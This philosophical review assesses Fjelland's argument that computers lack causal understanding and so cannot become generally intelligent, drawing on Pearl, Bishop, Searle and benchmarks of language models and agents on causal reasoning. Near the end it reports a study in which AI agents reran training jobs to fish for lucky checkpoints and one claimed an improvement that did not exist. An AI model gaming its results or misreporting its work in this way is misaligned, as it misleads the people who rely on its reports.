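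*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes a position between this view and Fjelland's. A system with an explicit causal model could reason flawlessly about interventions and still lack the bodily history that shapes which concepts and values people form. According to the paper, there is good evidence that human concepts are grounded in sensation and movement, but it does not show that a system needs a body to be generally intelligent. That seems right. The evidence gives Fjelland a reason to expect machines to think differently from us, but it does not establish his stronger claim that they cannot be generally intelligent.

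### The conversation with Mitsuku

Fjelland's only test of a computer in the paper is a conversation with the chatbot Mitsuku. Mitsuku won the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, five times between 2013 and 2019. Fjelland took his opening question from the 2008 contest, where a judge asked a program whose hand he would be holding if they took each other's hand. The program replied with a remark about living in eternity.

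Mitsuku answered correctly that they would be holding each other's hands, and called the question dumb. When Fjelland asked why it was dumb, the program replied that it wanted to know everything about him. He tried again, and it asked why it existed. Fjelland writes that any child could have explained what was odd about the question, and that computers fail at this "because they are not in the world".

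A simpler explanation may be that somebody had stored a reply to the question about hands but none to the follow-up. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, lists Mitsuku among the chatbots that rely partly on large stored tables of inputs and responses. If so, Mitsuku would have answered much as it did even with a body.

Fjelland could design a better test with Mill's method of difference, his own favourite rule. To show that a program failed because it lacked a body, he would have to compare programs that are alike except that some have bodies. One weak program's failure shows that not every chatbot passes the Turing test, but it doesn't show why the program failed, much less that no computer will ever pass. A single program without a body that could explain what is odd about the question would refute his diagnosis, and today's chatbots can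 do that easily.

### Fjelland after GPT-4

Fjelland returned to the subject after chatbots had become far better. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024) is his review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by the mathematician and AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. He calls the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressive, but thinks they have the same weaknesses that Dreyfus pointed out fifty years earlier. He keeps his conclusion about AGI, but drops the argument from causality and does not mention Pearl.

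Fjelland instead endorses Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They say that engineers need a mathematical model of a system before they can simulate it with AI, that nobody can make a complete model of a complex system, and that the brain is a complex system. Conversation is also a complex system. For example, the right length for a pause depends on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, the other person's social standing, and whether that person has just looked at a phone.

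Fjelland is using the claim that nobody can have a model of reality in a new way. In 2020 he used it to argue that having a model is not what separates people from computers. Here he gives the lack of a complete model as the reason computers will never match people. But people pause for about the right length of time in conversation without a complete model of each other, so it is not clear why a machine would need one. GPT-4's developers also did not have to write down a theory of conversation before they trained it.

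Fjelland adds an argument from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Because a computer is not in the world, it cannot distinguish between an object and a representation of it, and chatbots "will therefore always remain unreliable". Fjelland does not direct this argument at Pearl, but it is a better objection to him than the one about intervention. A computer with a diagram of the firing squad can delete an arrow and work out the result, but it cannot tell whether the diagram is wrong about the soldiers, whereas a witness to the execution might be able to.

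The objection is much weaker against a program that can act. Suppose a program predicts that a red button will get more clicks than a blue one, runs a trial and finds that the red one gets fewer. The program then has evidence that its representation was wrong, and can correct it. One may still doubt that it understands the difference between buttons and data about buttons, but it can become more reliable either way.

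### Two allied views

Bishop, writing in the same year as Fjelland's first paper, goes further. He calls Pearl's work a huge advance in the mathematics of causation, but he thinks computers cannot understand anything, whether they use neural networks or causal reasoning. One of his three arguments is Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers that look like a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what this man does.

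Pearl and Mackenzie treat Searle's Chinese room as a story about cheating with stored answers, which they have ruled out. Bishop correctly objects that Searle's rule book can be any program, including one that reasons with causal diagrams. However, the answers in Searle's story are as good as a native speaker's, so a machine could pass the Turing test, and so also the mini-Turing test, without understanding. Fjelland claims that computers cannot pass either test, and he allows that AGI need not have a mind. The Chinese room therefore does not support his conclusion, even if Searle is right.

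Bishop also argues that running a program never produces experience. For any fixed series of inputs, one can pair the program's successive states with the readings of a simple counter, or even with the changing states of a rock. If the program had experiences merely because it went through those states, the counter and the rock would have them too, which Bishop finds absurd. But the pairing works only for the inputs the program actually received, and the counter would not have responded to different ones. Anyone who agrees with Pearl that causal understanding includes what *would* have happened has reason to think this difference matters.

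*LLMs don't know anything* (Goddu, Noë and Thompson, 2024) takes the view closest to Fjelland's. It argues that language models are tools, not agents, and that they don't know anything, just as a map doesn't know the way home. Goddu and colleagues ask us to imagine lights on a wall that turn green, yellow, red and then green again. Someone can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of prediction can give us the idea of *making* something happen. They say that children develop this idea by experiencing their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

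This supports Fjelland's second premise better than his own argument does, since it explains why someone who had only ever observed might miss the point of causal talk. But the letter gives two different reasons why language models lack knowledge. The first is that they only predict, in which case a system that acts and learns from the results might acquire what they lack. The second is that people build them to serve human purposes. In that case acting would make no difference, but this is a poor reason to deny that something has knowledge, since people also breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog can know the way home.

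## Can language models and AI agents answer causal questions?

In 2023 Judea Pearl gave ChatGPT the firing squad story and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one of the soldiers had not fired. Its first response began with a statement that it is dangerous to shoot people. After more prompting, it responded that the other soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, which Pearl called an A+ answer.

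Pearl described this in an interview with his co-author Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), and said it had made him reconsider. Five years earlier, the two had put learning programs on the bottom rung of the ladder of causation. Pearl now said that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", since text can contain information from the second and third rungs. He thought a program that had learned from records of actual firing squads could not even have understood the question.

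### Why the theorem survives

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what anyone can infer from observations alone. The philosopher Justin Tiehen (2026) gives an example in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. Church records from Murcia, in Spain, show that between 1600 and 1836 rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains this. People pray for rain in a drought, and in that region long dry spells tend to end in rain. A program with only the church's records could not tell whether the prayers caused the rain.

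A language model, however, may have been trained on the economists' paper. In its basic training it learns which words tend to follow which, so it is still on the first rung with respect to words. But the text it learns from includes conclusions that people reached using experiments and causal assumptions. Since this is second-rung information, the theorem does not rule out second-rung answers from the model.

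Pearl put this more exactly in a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*. He said language models do not violate the ladder's restrictions, because they learn from "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me". So the theorem still holds for text, but the premise used to apply it to language models, that they have only first-rung information, is false. Fjelland's paper does not mention the theorem, but it relies on Pearl and Mackenzie's remark that learning programs work by association, and Pearl no longer thinks this settles which questions such programs can answer.

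In 2023 Pearl denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He predicted that a user who had prompted it through one problem would have to start from scratch on another with the same structure, such as one about inoculations. He rated reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, a little higher, at "level one and three-fourths". After many games of chess, such a program can tell which of two moves is more likely to win, but Pearl said it could infer nothing about a third move it had not tried, or about the first two combined. This seems too strict, since AlphaGo had to choose moves in positions it had never met, but it is a clear prediction about where such programs should fail.

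In the later interview Pearl also gave up part of his case for the mini-Turing test. He and Mackenzie had argued that a program that cheated would need to store an impossible number of answers. He now says a program can get round this if it can "steal from the Internet". He therefore proposes a harder test, in which the system is given raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, but no articles, and can run some experiments to see what it finds out. He thinks today's language models would fail.

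Yet Pearl's view is still as far from Fjelland's as it was in 2018. He sees no obstacle to reaching AGI by combining the strengths of language models with a calculus for interventions and counterfactuals, and he knows of no human capability that silicon could not reproduce.

### Questions about a given story

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 undergraduates who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment. Each question described two independent causes of the same effect. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The participants learned some facts about a society and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely another fact was.

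People tend to make two mistakes when an effect has two possible causes. If they learn that one cause is present, but nothing about the effect, they think the other cause is more likely too, although the causes are independent. They also make too little use of "explaining away". For example, when a car will not start, the battery may be flat or the tank may be empty. Finding the tank empty makes a flat battery less likely, because the empty tank already explains why the car will not start.

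GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the first mistake, rating one cause at about 50 whether or not the other was present. They did less well on explaining away. When told of one cause, Gemini clearly lowered its estimate of the other, GPT-4o lowered it slightly and Claude raised it. Dettki and colleagues also fitted a causal diagram with probabilities to the answers. Its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.88 for GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.83 for Claude, 0.77 for the students and 0.50 for the older GPT-3.5.

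The comparison may slightly favour the models, because the students answered with a slider that started at 50, which could have drawn their ratings towards the middle. All four models are long out of date, so the result matters mainly as a record that by 2024 language models could use a simple causal diagram about as well as students. Every question was about how likely one thing is, given that another is observed. Answering correctly requires the diagram, but none of the questions was about the effect of an intervention, such as a government moving people into cities.

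*METER* (2026) has three levels of questions based on Pearl's ladder, with separate questions for interventions and counterfactuals. A model reads a text, for instance about a patient with a blocked artery. An intervention question is about what would happen if doctors performed a procedure to open the artery, and a counterfactual question is about what would have happened had the past been different. The lowest level differs from Pearl's because it involves finding causes in the text, not associations in data. The text supplies the causal story at all three levels, so a good score would mostly confirm what Pearl conceded in 2023.

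Models do worse on causal questions when they aren't given a story to reason from. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 lowest, with 52.0. The answers often strayed from the premise or skipped the steps between a cause and a distant effect.

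Such questions have no single correct answer, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded all the answers. Half the score depended on whether the answer made each causal link explicit, and the other half on how well it covered a list of points for that question. A historian who wrote briefly and left obvious steps to the reader might score much lower. The scores are better evidence that models explain long chains of consequences carelessly than that they cannot reason about events that did not happen.

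### Reciting or reasoning

Passing any of these tests leaves doubt about how the model did it. In a conference poster, *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, Tiehen expected language models to pass that test eventually, but thought this would reveal a fault in the test. Although counterfactuals can't be seen, the word "counterfactual" is as visible as the word "red". A model could therefore learn which words usually follow a story about a firing squad and a question beginning "what if", and answer correctly without any grasp of interventions. It would depend entirely on people who can act and imagine, and who wrote down the results.

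Matej Zečević and colleagues argued similarly in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models repeat causal facts from their training text, and succeed because those facts are correlated with the questions people ask. Tiehen (2026) extends the argument to reasoning about minds. He proposes that models pass psychologists' tests about beliefs because they have learned how words like "belief" and "pain" go together, while people use a causal theory of what beliefs and pains do.

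Tiehen supports this with the theorem, which he takes to show that standard language models cannot learn causal relations. But his own point about words undermines this inference. If the training text contains statements about causes and reports of experiments, the theorem does not rule out that a model learns causal relations correctly from them. We need evidence about the model's behaviour to decide whether it does this or only matches words.

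Testing language models on systems that no text describes is useful because a model that only repeats text should do badly on them. Dettki and colleagues partly did this. In some versions of their questions high urbanization caused high mobility, and in others it caused low mobility, so a model could not rely on one memorised fact about cities. They found little sign that the models used more outside knowledge than the students did. However, the prompt still stated the causal relations in words, and Tiehen could say that the models had learned general patterns for words like "causes". But if those patterns gave the right answers for any new diagram, they would be hard to distinguish from the ability to reason with diagrams.

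Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind made this idea precise in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). Imagine a trader who checks a barometer every morning and then stocks either umbrellas or sunglasses. Suppose the trader keeps choosing well whatever changes, even if the climate gets wetter, the barometer breaks or somebody sets the needle by hand. Richens and Everitt proved that someone who knew the trader's choices under all such changes could reconstruct the causal diagram behind the trader's profits, including its probabilities. The diagram would show that air pressure affects both the needle and the rain, and that the needle does not affect the rain. The method is to mix two changes in different proportions and find the point where the trader switches from umbrellas to sunglasses, which reveals the odds implied by the trader's choices.

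The theorem's conditions are demanding:

- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- It chooses optimally under every mixture of changes to single variables. (If it is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is only approximately right.)
- No single choice is best under all the changes.
- The choice does not influence the other variables that matter to success, as stocking umbrellas does not influence the weather.

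An agent that met these conditions would have a causal model, at least in the sense that its choices would contain all the information in one. This would be true whether the agent acquired the model through a body, from experiments or from reading. But the theorem does not apply to a system that copes with some changes and fails with others, which fairly describes today's language models.

### Agents that run their own experiments

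In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tried something close to Pearl's proposal to give a machine raw data and let it experiment. They simulated failing production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, and gave an agent up to 15 experiments to find out what was wrong. Each system had about 25 controls. Some acted on the cause of the trouble, some only relieved symptoms, some did harm and the rest did nothing. The researchers gave the controls realistic names and units but assigned their causal roles at random, so an agent could not succeed by remembering, for example, what fertiliser does. It had to recommend a fix that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the causes correctly.

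GPT-6 Astra did both in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. The GPT-6 models usually found a control that mattered and moved it in the right direction. They failed mostly because they missed a second control or got the dose wrong.

This counts against the view that language models can only recite, because Astra could not have learned from its training text which control was which. However, a simple script found a working fix in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for Astra. The script measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. Nobody would say the script understands the system, so finding a working fix is weak evidence of understanding. The explanations are better evidence, because the script was poor at stating the causes.

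The results give some support to Pearl's doubt about combining A and B. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss and the agent had to fix both, Astra succeeded in 6% of cases and Sol in none. But when two controls worked mainly in combination, Astra succeeded in 61% and Sol in 50%. Poor record-keeping also caused some of the failures. The agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let Astra see the whole history, its rate of full success rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

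Agents did much better when they didn't have to frame the question themselves. In a second set of tests, the question named the cause and effect to investigate, and nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in their best set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best of these models on harder questions of the same sort, but it almost never repaired a failing system. Deciding what to investigate seems to be a separate skill from answering a causal question, and most models are much worse at it.

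*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used randomly generated systems. Agents recovered the causal structure better when they combined observation with intervention, and even strong agents struggled when they could only intervene. Agents often stopped too early, and they improved when they had to check their conclusions against the evidence.

The result most favourable to Fjelland comes from *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), which compared how well people and language models work out which objects, or combinations of objects, switch on a machine. In earlier studies, where adults only watched, they did badly at finding combinations, but here they could choose their own tests and did well. Language models did not consistently gain from choosing, and they did worse than the best people on combinations. The experiment does not show whether acting helps people more because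 they have bodies or because they are better at choosing what to try next.

The research group Epoch AI set a much harder task: inventing a better way to train a language model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for slower training, and Sol seems to have copied the part responsible for that remaining gain from existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 reported one.

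Both agents intervened constantly by changing a training program, running it and measuring the result. Fjelland said computers could not do this, and the agents did it but learned very little from it. But few people could have invented the human method either, so the test measures research talent more than the ability to learn from an intervention. Knowledge from reading helped more than the experiments did. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data evidently included the method, scored highest by partly rebuilding it, although its version still fell short of the original.

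Both agents repeated nearly identical runs and benefited from the luckiest ones, and their notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". So the agents could tell a real effect from good luck, but their reports obscured the difference. Tiehen had said that regular lying in pursuit of a goal would be far better evidence of understanding other minds than any test score. These reports come close to such lying, though Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents meant to cheat or were confused.

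Fjelland might repeat that people chose the problem and the agent was their tool, but that reply applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist that comes up with its own research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. This is a modest achievement, since the workshop accepts 70% of submissions, but the program chose what to change and what to measure in its experiments.

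### Intervention without a body

This evidence contradicts two of Fjelland's claims. He said that computers cannot pass the mini-Turing test, but the test requires only correct answers about a simple story, and ordinary chatbots can now give them. He also said that computers cannot intervene, but the agents in these tests had no bodies and intervened in software. The best of them used the results to repair systems that no book describes.

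Fjelland's premise that causal knowledge requires intervention also looks doubtful, though the evidence against it is less direct. The models in Dettki and colleagues' experiment answered correctly without intervening. Fjelland could follow Tiehen and deny that they had knowledge, but Tiehen also makes an argument that is awkward for Fjelland. He points out that Pearl puts most animals on the bottom rung although they have bodies, and infers that giving a language model robot arms would not guarantee causal understanding.

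The tests do not address Fjelland's claim about being in the world or his conclusion about AGI. Every system that Chen and colleagues built came with a list of controls that always included the right fix. In Roszak's story, by contrast, the psychiatrist never considers the cause of his patients' misery. Researchers could also test agents for this by leaving the real cause off the list and seeing whether the agent notices.
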